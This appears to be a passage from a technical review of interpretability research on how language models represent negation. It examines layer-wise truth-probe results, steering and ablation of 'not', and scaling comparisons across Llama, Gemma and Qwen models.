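The AUROC on affirmative test statements is close to 1 from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it is near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovers in the middle layers. Probes trained on *cities* work well on *neg_cities* in layers 15, 20, 25 and 30, where the paper compares all its tasks with each other.

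Chance can't explain the values near 0. With 239 true and 239 false test statements, an uninformative probe would nearly always score within about 0.05 of 0.5. Memorisation is also an unlikely cause. A probe with 4,096 weights could memorise 1,116 statements, and a probe that had memorised "Paris goes with France" would rank negated statements about Paris backwards. But a probe could do this in every layer, so memorisation doesn't explain why the reversal disappears halfway through the network.

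Accuracy on affirmative statements is almost the same at layer 6 as at layer 20, so it doesn't reveal the change. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which studies how text placed before a statement alters its truth direction, reports that probing accuracy peaks in the middle layers in all its models and datasets. This fits the recovery in Llama-3.1-8B, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on affirmative statements would have ranked negated ones backwards in earlier layers, which only a test on negated statements can show.

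### How the two directions change in strength

Poulis and colleagues also calculated the share of truth-related variance that $t_G$ and $t_P$ explain at each layer. Truth-related variance here means the variance in the averages that Bürger and colleagues used to count the main directions.

| Layer | Relative depth | Share of $t_G$ | Share of $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.22 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
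| 12 | 0.38 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.50 | larger than that of $t_P$ | falling |

The crossover layer, where $t_G$ first explains more than $t_P$, therefore lies between relative depths 0.38 and 0.5. LLaMA-2-13B follows a similar sequence slightly earlier, and its directions are aligned by a relative depth of 0.38.

The shares probably come from more topics than the probe results do. If the calculation had used only *cities* and *neg_cities*, its four averages would all lie in the plane of $t_G$ and $t_P$, and the two shares would add up to at least 1. They add up to about 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so the rest must come from variation outside that plane, presumably from the other topics in Bürger and colleagues' data.

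The share of variance that $t_P$ explains can also fall without $t_P$ getting shorter, because each layer adds updates to the residual stream and may increase the total truth-related variance. Comparing the two directions' shares within one layer avoids this problem, because the total is the same for both. At layer 7, $t_P$ explains almost four times as much variance as $t_G$. At layer 12 they explain the same amount, so $t_G$ has roughly doubled in length relative to $t_P$.

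### From the shares to the probe's scores

The shares make it possible to calculate whether an affirmative probe should succeed on negated statements in each layer. For a mass-mean probe, the answer depends on the sign of

$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $t_G$ and $t_P$, the variance along $t_G$ is $|t_G|^2 + c^2|t_P|^2$, and the variance along $t_P$ is $|t_P|^2 + c^2|t_G|^2$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the total truth-related variance $V$ gives

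$$\text{share}(t_G) - \text{share}(t_P) = \frac{(1-c^2)\,(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2)}{V}$$

Both $V$ and $1-c^2$ are positive as long as the two directions aren't parallel. The difference between the shares therefore has the same sign as $t_A \cdot t_N$, even if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are not quite perpendicular.

| Layer | Difference between the shares | Predicted result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 | inversion |
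| 12 | about 0 | chance |
| 16 | positive | correct ranking |

The first and last predictions agree with the probes' AUROCs. The middle one fits a transition between layer 10, where the ranking is still reversed, and layer 15, where it is correct. It also agrees with Bürger and colleagues' finding that true and false negated statements don't separate along $t_A$ in layer 12. They used LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a closely related earlier model with the same number of layers.

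These predictions come from approximate shares and rest on several assumptions. The two-direction equation has to describe the averages well enough that differences between topics add about equally to both shares. The shares seem to cover several topics, but they have to hold for cities in particular. The formula is for mass-mean probes, whereas Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives more weight to directions with little variation within each class. If activations vary less along $t_G$ than along $t_P$, logistic regression could rank negated statements correctly at layers before $t_G$ becomes the longer direction.

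Estimating the size of the inversion requires stronger assumptions. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ is the difference between the shares divided by their sum. At layer 7 this cosine is −0.58, an angle of about 126 degrees. If the activations in each class are also normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements would have an AUROC of about 0.04 on negated ones, and a probe with 0.99 would have about 0.09.

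Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B provide a check on this calculation. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415 and the affirmative AUROC was 0.981. From these values, the same method predicts an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated statements, but the measured value was 0.079. The method correctly predicts the reversal but underestimates its strength, so its numbers for Llama-3.1-8B are only a rough guide.

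### Whether early probes "capture sentence polarity"

Poulis and colleagues say that probes in early layers primarily capture sentence polarity. Polarity alone cannot make a probe rank false negated statements above true ones, but the truth of the un-negated claim can. A probe trained on *cities* also cannot learn polarity, because every sentence in that dataset is affirmative.

The wording matters because it suggests the wrong fix. If the early probes had mixed polarity into their scores, one could correct them by estimating $\mathbf{p}$ and moving the cut-off for negated statements, as Bürger and colleagues' lie detector does. But the probes' scores for negated statements are in reverse order, and moving the cut-off can't fix that. A user would have to use a direction closer to $t_G$ or reverse the scores of negated statements, which requires knowing which statements are negated.

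Poulis and colleagues also conclude that factual truth emerges early and separates from features such as polarity only in the middle layers. More exactly, a probe at the full stop can detect the truth of the claim from layer 4 onward, and the truth of the whole sentence becomes the stronger signal between layers 12 and 16.

### Is the two-dimensional subspace only a stage?

Poulis and colleagues infer from the changing shares that the two-dimensional truth subspace belongs to a transitional phase of the model's computation and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The first claim is well supported in Llama-3.1-8B, at least for the equal strength of the two directions. The second depends on what "universal" means. Bürger and colleagues use the word for a pattern that recurs across model families and sizes. They didn't claim that the pattern holds at every layer, so the new results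 limit where their finding applies but don't contradict it.

Choosing the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance may even have favoured layers in the transition. Within a dataset of one polarity, the squared distance between the average true and false activations is $4(|t_G|^2 + |t_P|^2)$ if the two directions are perpendicular, so it is large where both directions are strong.

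LLaMA-2-13B fits this explanation. The rule selected layer 14 of the chat version, which falls between the perpendicular stage (layers 11 and 12) and the aligned stage (layer 15) in Marks and Tegmark's plots of the base version. The selection rule may tend to pick layers where both directions are strong, which would partly explain why similar planes appeared in so many models.

A stage where the two directions are equally strong is clearer than a two-dimensional stage, because two directions of unequal length still span a plane. A falling share therefore doesn't show that the plane collapses into a line after layer 16. To show that, one would have to find that $t_P$ no longer separates true from false statements there once its overlap with $t_G$ has been subtracted.

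The same question arises at layer 7, where $t_G$ has a share of about 0.1. If the model had not yet combined the claim with the "not", the true share would be 0, but an estimate from real data would be higher because the fit averages over a limited number of datasets. With twelve datasets whose truth directions vary independently, this variation alone would give $t_G$ a share of about 0.06. The reported share is larger, but not by enough to be sure that a general truth direction already exists at layer 7. Training a probe on both polarities at that layer and checking it on other topics would be a better test.

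The timing may also differ a lot between models. Laubrock trained probes on affirmative statements two thirds of the way through OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, around layer 21 of 32. In the base versions, these probes still ranked negated statements mostly backwards, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the reversal is over by layer 15. Either the transition comes much later in the two base models, or $t_G$ never overtakes $t_P$ in them. Supervised fine-tuning ended the reversal in both, so it could also matter that Poulis and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned model.

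The main finding of the two-direction account still holds. In layer 12, $t_G$ separates true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98, while a probe trained on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones. The truth of the whole sentence can therefore be read from an earlier layer than those where the affirmative probe tracks it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained only on affirmative city statements fails on negated ones in the first third of the network but not in the second half. Negated training examples are therefore essential for a probe at layer 7 or 12 and much less important at layer 20. Any claim about whether a truth probe generalises to negation should state the layer.

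### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments so far, the model read each statement without instructions. Poulis and colleagues repeated the probing with four prompts that ask for a judgement. The simplest puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Others ask for "TRUE or FALSE" or ask whether the model can evaluate the statement. The probe again reads the final token, which is now part of "Answer:" rather than the statement.

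A probe trained and tested on *cities* performs about the same in each layer with or without these instructions, and so does one trained and tested on *neg_cities*. But when the prompt asks for a judgement, truth directions for arithmetic and for statements that require counting appear in later layers. The instructions also change the directions, even for the city statements. In the same layer, probes trained with and without an instruction have a low cosine similarity, while probes trained with differently worded instructions are close to one another.

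Poulis and colleagues also took probes trained without instructions and tested them on activations from the "Is the following correct?" prompt. For both affirmative and negated city statements, performance dropped in a few layers and then recovered. This result is compatible with the low cosine similarity. In 4,096 dimensions, two probes can point in quite different directions and still rank the same statements correctly, as long as both have a component along a direction that separates true statements from false ones well.

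Transfer between affirmative and negated statements stays high under all five conditions in layers 15, 20, 25 and 30. These layers all come after the reversal, so the comparison can't show whether asking for a judgement makes the reversal end earlier. Testing the affirmative probe on negated statements in layers 4 to 14 under each prompt would answer that.

The instruction helps most clearly with probes trained on arithmetic expressions such as "37 + 15 = 52". Without an instruction, these probes transfer poorly to city statements. With the instruction "Is the following correct?", they rank affirmative and negated city statements almost perfectly, even though their training data contain neither cities nor the word "not". An association between a city and a country can't explain this result, because the probes couldn't have learned it from arithmetic.

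A direction common to arithmetic and negated sentences could represent truth or the answer the model is about to give. The correct answer to "Is the following correct?" is "yes" for every true statement, affirmative or negated, and the model prepares its answer at the final token. Probes for prompts that ask for "True" are closely aligned with probes for prompts that ask for "Yes", so the direction is unlikely to encode one particular word, but it could still encode agreement in general.

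Two control prompts of the same token length as "Is the following correct?" help isolate the cause. One puts the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Truth directions then emerge in about the same layers as with no prompt, so neither the extra length nor the word "Answer:" accounts for the change. The other, which begins with "Read the following sentence", shifts the layers in which truth directions emerge but doesn't improve transfer between tasks the way asking for a judgement does. The improvement in transfer from arithmetic to city statements doesn't appear in the same form in the Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested.

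### What the probes leave untested

The layer-by-layer curve for negation comes only from city statements. Their fixed template and the strong associations between cities and countries may make $t_P$ unusually prominent. A topic with weaker associations might show a shorter reversal or none, and scientific facts in varied wording might behave differently. Averages over several topics, such as the variance shares, can't rule this out.

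Poulis and colleagues measured only how well the probes classify, so their results do not show what the model does with the directions. One test would be to remove $t_P$ at layer 7 and check whether $t_G$ still grows by layer 16. If $t_G$ no longer grew, the model would probably be using the truth of the claim to work out the truth of the sentence; otherwise, the two might develop separately. Bürger and colleagues had already listed interventions on the two-dimensional subspace as future work.

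Reading only the final token also makes it hard to tell at which layer the model combines "not" with the claim. The crossover between layers 12 and 16 shows when the truth of the whole sentence becomes the stronger signal at the full stop. The model could have combined the two at an earlier token, such as the country name, and copied the result to the full stop several layers later. It could also have copied the claim and the "not" separately and combined them only at the full stop. Both processes would produce the same AUROCs across layers at the final token.

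## How models carry "not" through their layers

Probes at the full stop show when the truth of a negated sentence becomes readable there, but not how information about the "not" reached that position or whether the model uses it. Five studies from 2026 investigate this by changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. Like Marks and Tegmark, they patch in activations from another sentence or add a direction (also called steering). Some also use ablation, which switches off part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero.

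Several of these studies detect a representation of "not" in early layers, where probes trained on affirmative statements still score false negated statements above true ones. The two findings are compatible, but they don't explain why the model takes so many layers to apply the "not".

### Completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters and examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail. Their prompts come in pairs, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and the same words with "not" in place of "indeed". The right answer is "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, for a total of 648 pairs.

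A model counts as correct when it gives the right answer a higher logit (the raw score of a possible next token) than the other answer. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% on negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, "not" moved the scores in the right direction. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model still answers the negated prompt wrongly, even though "not" reduced the lead by 4 points.

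Zhou and colleagues tested whether information about "not" reaches the phrase it negates. They took the activations at the last token of the negated phrase ("amphibian"), reduced them to two principal components and fitted a linear classifier to separate negated from affirmative prompts. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts. The token itself is the same in both kinds of prompt, so only attention can have brought in the difference. This is strong evidence that early attention moves information about "not" onto the negated phrase. It isn't evidence that the model uses the information there, and their layer-by-layer interventions don't test this because they act only at the last token of the prompt.

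Those interventions let the last token attend only to itself and to the meaningless token that starts every prompt, so an attention block can't bring in anything from the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this in a few layers around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Doing it around layer 17 raised accuracy, and doing it in much later layers made little difference. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also suggested that the middle layers matter for negation.

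Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain around layer 17 to shortcut heads. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and the shortcut heads promote words that usually go with the phrase, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Ablating every attention block from layer 17 onwards raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. In all six models, the best layer to start ablating from was past the halfway point. Because they chose that layer using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, the gains are probably a little too high.

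Attention plays a small role in the late layers, but multilayer perceptrons in roughly layers 17 to 25 still help produce the answer, for example by promoting "England" and "USA" after "not in Asia".

### Why adding up clues fails

Models can complete some prompts by adding up the effects of individual words. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each independently raise the score of "Italy". "Not" can't contribute in this way, because it can precede any phrase and doesn't favour any particular answer.

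Suppose that "amphibian" puts "frog" 3 points ahead of "dog", that "mammal" puts it 3 points behind, and that "not" always changes the gap by the same amount. To get "not an amphibian" right, that amount has to be below −3, say −4:

| Phrase | Gap from the noun | Gap from "not" | Total | Model's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indeed an amphibian | 3 | 0 | 3 | frog | frog |
| indeed a mammal | −3 | 0 | −3 | dog | dog |
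| not an amphibian | 3 | −4 | −1 | dog | dog |
| not a mammal | −3 | −4 | −7 | dog | frog |

No other amount works for all four rows, for the same reason that no weighted sum can compute an exclusive or (XOR). So the effect of "not" has to depend on the phrase that follows it.

A model could meet this requirement by suppressing words related to "amphibian", or by constructing a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes other animals. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both. They converted the attention outputs at the end of the prompt directly into scores for words. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Using a language model as annotator, they found that in more than 80% of examples, a word related to the negated phrase was among the ten most promoted in at least one of layers 10 to 18. The original concept was among the most suppressed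 words in more than 30% of examples.

They conclude that construction plays the larger role. The 80% figure comes from a lenient test, since ten words in each of nine layers give 90 chances of a match. The stronger evidence is that the matches peak at layer 14, where ablation does the most damage.

At the negated phrase itself, the activations look much more like a simple sum of "not" and the phrase. Adding "not" shifts the activations of different phrases in a similar direction, as would happen if the model had stored the two separately and not yet combined them.

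### Attention heads in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual heads that handle negation in an older model with 12 layers. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and scored each with a Negation Effect Score:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

Here $a$ is the affirmative beginning of a sentence, $n$ is its negated version, and $t$ is the target word for both. For sentences about capital cities, the average score was 2.04, so the target was typically about 7.7 times as probable without the negation.

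Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure, which is hard to justify. If the target is the true capital, its probability should fall after "not". It fell in every capital sentence, yet they report a failure rate of 100%. The score usefully measures how much negation changes a prediction, but its sign doesn't show whether the change is correct.

They then patched activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one, layer by layer and head by head. The most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6, with head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4 standing out. They chose these heads using sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Ablating them on held-out sentences of the same type raised the score for "can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never", while ablating random heads had little effect. The heads therefore don't depend on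 one particular negative word, at least in this kind of sentence.

It is less clear whether these heads carry the "not". If they do, patching in activations from the affirmative sentence should make the output more like the affirmative output and bring the score closer to 0. Instead, patching raised the average for ability sentences above its starting value of 0.96. On xNot360, an outside collection of 360 more natural sentence pairs, ablation lowered the average slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of less than 1% in the ratio of the two probabilities. The experiment shows that some heads in the middle of GPT-2 Small affect these predictions, but it is weak evidence for a general negation mechanism.

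### Adding and removing "not" in translation

The clearest causal results come from Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They studied six instruction-tuned models as these translated short sentences from English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference between the activations of a negated sentence and its affirmative twin over 150 pairs:

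$$d = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{aff}}\right)$$

While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of $d$ to that sentence's activations at one layer. Adding it should negate the translation of a sentence like "She is at the store", and subtracting it should remove the negation from a negated one. To count as a success, the translation also had to be in the right language and keep the rest of the sentence's content.

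They chose the layer for each model on English sentences and kept it for the other languages. These are the percentages of successful additions and removals, using each language's own direction:

| Model | Layer | Change | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | add "not" | 86.9 | 65.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 77.0 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
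| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | add "not" | 98.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 88.0 | 95.9 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | add "not" | 99.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 95.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | add "not" | 90.9 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 97.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 92.7 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | add "not" | 98.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
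| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | add "not" | 94.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 |
| | | remove "not" | 91.0 | 74.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

The English direction also worked in all four languages, adding negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Random vectors of the same length typically added no negations and removed them in at most 8% of cases, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.

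The direction does more than insert or delete a word. In 44 cases, a model translated a Chinese negation with an English word such as "unwilling" rather than "not". Subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning in 30 of them, for example by changing "unwilling to participate" to "want to participate".

Steering success rates generally rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell. Nguyen and colleagues tested only layers between 10% and 55% of each model's depth, so their results don't cover later layers. They also trained probes to detect whether a sentence was negated. The probes were accurate over a much wider range of layers than the one where steering worked best, so detecting negation at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering there will control the output.

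### Registering "not" and computing truth

To translate "We will not finish the chapter tonight", the model must keep the "not", but it doesn't need to decide whether the sentence is true. The direction $d$ comes from comparing negated with affirmative sentences. It therefore corresponds to the polarity direction $\mathbf{p}$ with its sign reversed, rather than to $t_P$ or $t_G$, which both depend on truth.

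A model registers "not" when its activations differ between affirmative and negated sentences. It computes the truth of the negated sentence when it combines that difference with the truth of the un-negated claim. The results for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B (base and instruction-tuned) show how far apart these can be:

| Result | Layer | Token | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" is readable | 4 | end of the negated phrase | base | Zhou and colleagues |
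| Truth of the un-negated claim is readable | 4 | full stop | instruct | Poulis and colleagues |
| Steering reverses translations | 10 | source sentence | instruct | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Attention is essential for negated prompts | around 14 | end of the prompt | base | Zhou and colleagues |
| $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$ | between 12 and 16 | full stop | instruct | Poulis and colleagues |

If a layer stores the claim and the "not" along separate directions, a probe for "not" can be perfect even though a truth probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0 on negated ones. Layer 10 of the instruct version comes close to this. The "not" is available there, and changing it reverses a translation, but the affirmative truth probe still ranks false negated city statements above true ones.

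In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They gave the models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. When the two sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities match, so computing it again requires an exclusive or.

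Doan and colleagues searched for parts of the activation that they could swap between prompts to change only one of these quantities. They found such parts for the polarity of each sentence and for the agreement between them. This supports the view that the model represents "not" separately from the result of applying it. However, the prompt supplies the facts in this task, whereas judging "Paris is not in France" requires knowledge from training.

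### Possible reasons for the delay

At least eight layers separate the first signs of "not" from the point where the truth of the whole sentence becomes the stronger signal, and this gap remains unexplained.

Negation may be delayed because the model has to retrieve a fact before it can negate it. But the un-negated claim is already readable at the full stop from layer 4, which is far too early to explain the delay if that signal is the retrieved fact. The signal may instead reflect only the association between "Paris" and "France", as Marks and Tegmark suggested for early layers, and the model might retrieve the fact later. Probes on city statements can't distinguish these cases.

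Experiments on open questions are evidence against the idea that models strictly retrieve an answer first and negate it afterwards. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and used patching to trace the effect of "not" through Gemma 3-12B. The effect first reached the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"), mainly in layers 8 to 11. It then passed from those words to the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25, where the direct route from "not" had little effect.

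The "not" then weakened the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened the support for another city. So Gemma doesn't seem to decide what to exclude by first retrieving "Madrid". But the model may handle "Paris is not in France" differently, because that sentence already names the country, while this question leaves the answer open. Yoon and colleagues also traced only cases where the model had found a suitable alternative.

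The delay may also come from reading different tokens. Zhou and colleagues detected the negation at the end of the negated phrase, whereas Poulis and colleagues probed the full stop. If the model applies the "not" at the word "France" and later copies the result to the full stop, the essential attention around layer 14 occurs at about the right time to do the copying. However, Bürger and colleagues' $t_G$ already works for both polarities at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, so at least some of the combined information must reach the full stop before layer 14.

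Other evidence confirms that position matters but doesn't show where the combination happens. In the least successful of their checks, Doan and colleagues changed the claim's polarity at its last token in 88.1% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini. The rates were much lower at the token where the model answers. In the translation study, probes for "not" reached perfect accuracy in middle layers at both the verb and the sentence's last token, usually the full stop. Information about "not" therefore reaches the end of the sentence, where the model could also apply it. Testing a truth probe at the country name in every layer would help decide between these accounts.

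The task may matter too. Zhou and colleagues had models complete sentences, and Nguyen and colleagues had them translate. A model could do well at both tasks without judging whether a finished statement is true. Poulis and colleagues measured the early reversal without asking for that judgment either. They also probed early layers with prompts that do ask for it, but their results for transfer from affirmative to negated statements under those prompts come only from layers after the reversal. Laubrock found the reversal in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus even with prompts that asked for a judgment, so asking for one isn't enough to remove the reversal in every model.

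None of these studies settles which explanation is right, and more than one could be. A direct test would combine their methods on the same city statements, subtracting the "not" direction at an early layer while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes "The city of Paris is not in France", then measuring the score along $t_G$ at layer 16. If the score rose to the level of the affirmative sentence, the model would be using the early "not" to compute the truth of the sentence. Repeating the subtraction at later layers would show when it stops affecting the score, and restricting it to single tokens would show at which tokens the "not" still affects the score.

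## Whether larger models handle negation better, or earlier

A larger model might do better on negated statements in either of two ways. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might rank negated ones correctly at the layer a researcher chooses, where the same kind of probe fails in a smaller model. Or the probe might start to work at a smaller relative depth. Either can happen without the other. Suppose both models reach the crossover, where the probe starts to work, at a relative depth of 0.4, and a researcher reads the smaller model at 0.38 and the larger one at 0.41. The larger model will look better at negation, although the crossover comes equally early in both.

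### Eight Llama models at one layer each

Bao and colleagues compared four Llama models, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned for conversation or instructions. They used Bürger and colleagues' six topics, trained probes on the affirmative statements about one topic, and tested them on the negated statements about the same topic. They tried four kinds of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean probing, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. A probe succeeded on a topic if its AUROC, averaged over three runs, was above 0.5. These are the numbers of topics, out of six, on which the probes succeeded:

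| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

They also tested Mistral-7B, which they rank between Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B in overall ability. Its probes succeeded on four topics, with only a marginal result on scientific facts, so it fits the same pattern.

The test statements concern the same facts as the training statements, so a probe that had memorised the affirmative statements would rank their negations backwards. But memorisation can't explain the differences between models. It should be easiest with Llama-3.1-70B, which has the longest activation vectors of the four, yet that model's probes did best.

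### The model, the probe or the training data

Bao and colleagues read Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion as a criticism of the probing method, but argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model. Their main reason is that the same four kinds of probe fail in one model and succeed in another. The four also perform almost alike from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Since simple probes can't do much computation, their success on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct suggests that the model already represents affirmative and negated statements in a common form.

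The argument works well when the probe succeeds on negated statements. The two-direction equation implies that a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly only if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and a layer that had not combined the claim with the "not" would have no $t_G$.

LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at layer 12 and Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 both have a truth direction, $t_G$, that works for affirmative and negated statements, but training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't find it. A failed transfer in Llama-2-7B is therefore no evidence that the model lacks such a direction. Checking for one would require training a probe on both polarities in that model and testing it on other topics.

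The failure could come from the training data, as well as from the model or the probe. Bao and colleagues are right that the angle between $t_A$ and $t_G$ is a property of the model, not the probe. But a large angle at one layer is not enough to support their conclusion that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is a counterexample if a single preprint's result holds up.

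They left out TTPD, Bürger and colleagues' lie detector, for the same reason. They expected it to have little advantage in capable models, where $t_A$ and $t_G$ lie closer together. They did try it on Llama-3.1-8B with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and its outputs resembled those of mass-mean probing. This similarity is expected when both methods train on balanced data, so it doesn't show that negated training examples are unnecessary.

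### How much an AUROC above 0.5 proves

The threshold for success is low. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the angle $\theta$ between the affirmative direction and the general one satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{|t_P|}{|t_G|}$$

A mass-mean probe's AUROC on negated statements rises above 0.5 when $t_G$ becomes longer than $t_P$, which is when $\theta$ falls below 45 degrees. An affirmative direction 44 degrees from $t_G$ would still count as consistent with $t_G$.

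Probes can also score above 0.5 by chance. In 95% of samples, an uninformative probe would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 on the negated statements about animal classes, and between 0.47 and 0.53 on those about cities. If every probe were uninformative and the topics were independent, a model would have an even chance of scoring above 0.5 on each topic, and would do so on four or more of the six topics 34% of the time. The count of four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore weak evidence by itself, and how far the probes scored above 0.5 matters more.

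The zero for Llama-2-7B is more informative. If the probes there ranked negated statements at random, they would fail on all six topics only about once in 64 attempts, so they probably tended to rank them backwards. The failure on Spanish translations also suggests this, because that was the only topic for which Bao and colleagues found a clear separation between true and false statements in Llama-2-7B. A weak truth signal may explain the other five failures, but it probably doesn't explain this one. A $t_P$ longer than $t_G$ would easily explain it.

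### A layer before the crossover

Llama-2-7B might still pass the same test a few layers later if $t_P$ was the longer direction in the layer that Bao and colleagues tested. They chose each model's layer by the variance ratio, and this rule can favour a layer where an affirmative probe fails.

In this invented example, both layers have the same variance within each class:

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
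|---|---|---|
| Squared length of $t_G$ | 1 | 3 |
| Squared length of $t_P$ | 4 | 1 |
| Sum (separation within one polarity) | 5 | 4 |
| Difference (ranking of negated statements) | −3 | 2 |

The rule selects the earlier layer, where the probe ranks negated statements backwards, so the model looks inconsistent even though it would pass at the later layer. Pooling affirmative and negated statements before computing the ratio avoids this problem. Bao and colleagues based each topic's curve on affirmative, negated and compound statements. If they computed the ratio for each kind of statement and then averaged, the problem remains.

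Bao and colleagues probably read the models that succeeded on four topics at layers where the change was partly complete. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B they used layers 12 and 13, early in the range where Poulis and colleagues found the crossover in the Instruct version. For both versions of Llama-2-13B they used layer 13, which falls between the perpendicular and aligned stages in Marks and Tegmark's plots of the base version. The crossover needn't come at the same layer for every topic, so success on only some topics would be expected at such layers.

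There is no comparable layer-by-layer evidence for Llama-2-7B here. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for affirmative statements was most accurate at layer 16 of that model, while Bao and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of the base version and layer 13 of the Chat version. Repeating their test at layers 16 to 24 would take little work and would show whether the model stays inconsistent on negated statements or becomes consistent in later layers.

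### Size, generation and fine-tuning

The Llama comparison also mixes size with generation. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, but its probes succeeded on four topics rather than none. It matched Llama-2-13B, which has over 60% more parameters. Bao and colleagues' claim concerns general capability, measured by standard benchmarks, rather than size. Newer training can raise capability without adding parameters, so the Llama-3.1-8B result fits their claim, but the table provides little evidence about the effect of size alone.

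The fairest comparison in the table is between the Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They are from the same generation, both had instruction tuning, and Bao and colleagues read both at a relative depth of 0.41. The larger model succeeded on six topics and the smaller on four. Bao and colleagues stored the 70B models' numbers at a lower precision of 8 bits to fit the models into their graphics cards' memory. Such rounding mostly adds noise, so it is unlikely to explain the larger model's better result. The comparison supports an effect of size at that depth, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, which differ by two topics out of six.

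More capable models also did better on compound statements. For this test, Bao and colleagues trained their probes on affirmative and negated statements together, which should have largely cancelled $t_P$ out of the probes. A shrinking $t_P$ therefore can't be the only cause of the improvement. More capable models may represent truth more strongly in general, which may also explain some of their advantage on negated statements. The choice of layer could also matter, since true and false conjunctions separate a few layers later than true and false simple statements in LLaMA-13B.

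A large model isn't necessary for an affirmative probe to work on negated statements. Besides Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues tested three other instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 2.1 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 28 | 3,072 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 8.9 billion | 42 | 3,584 |

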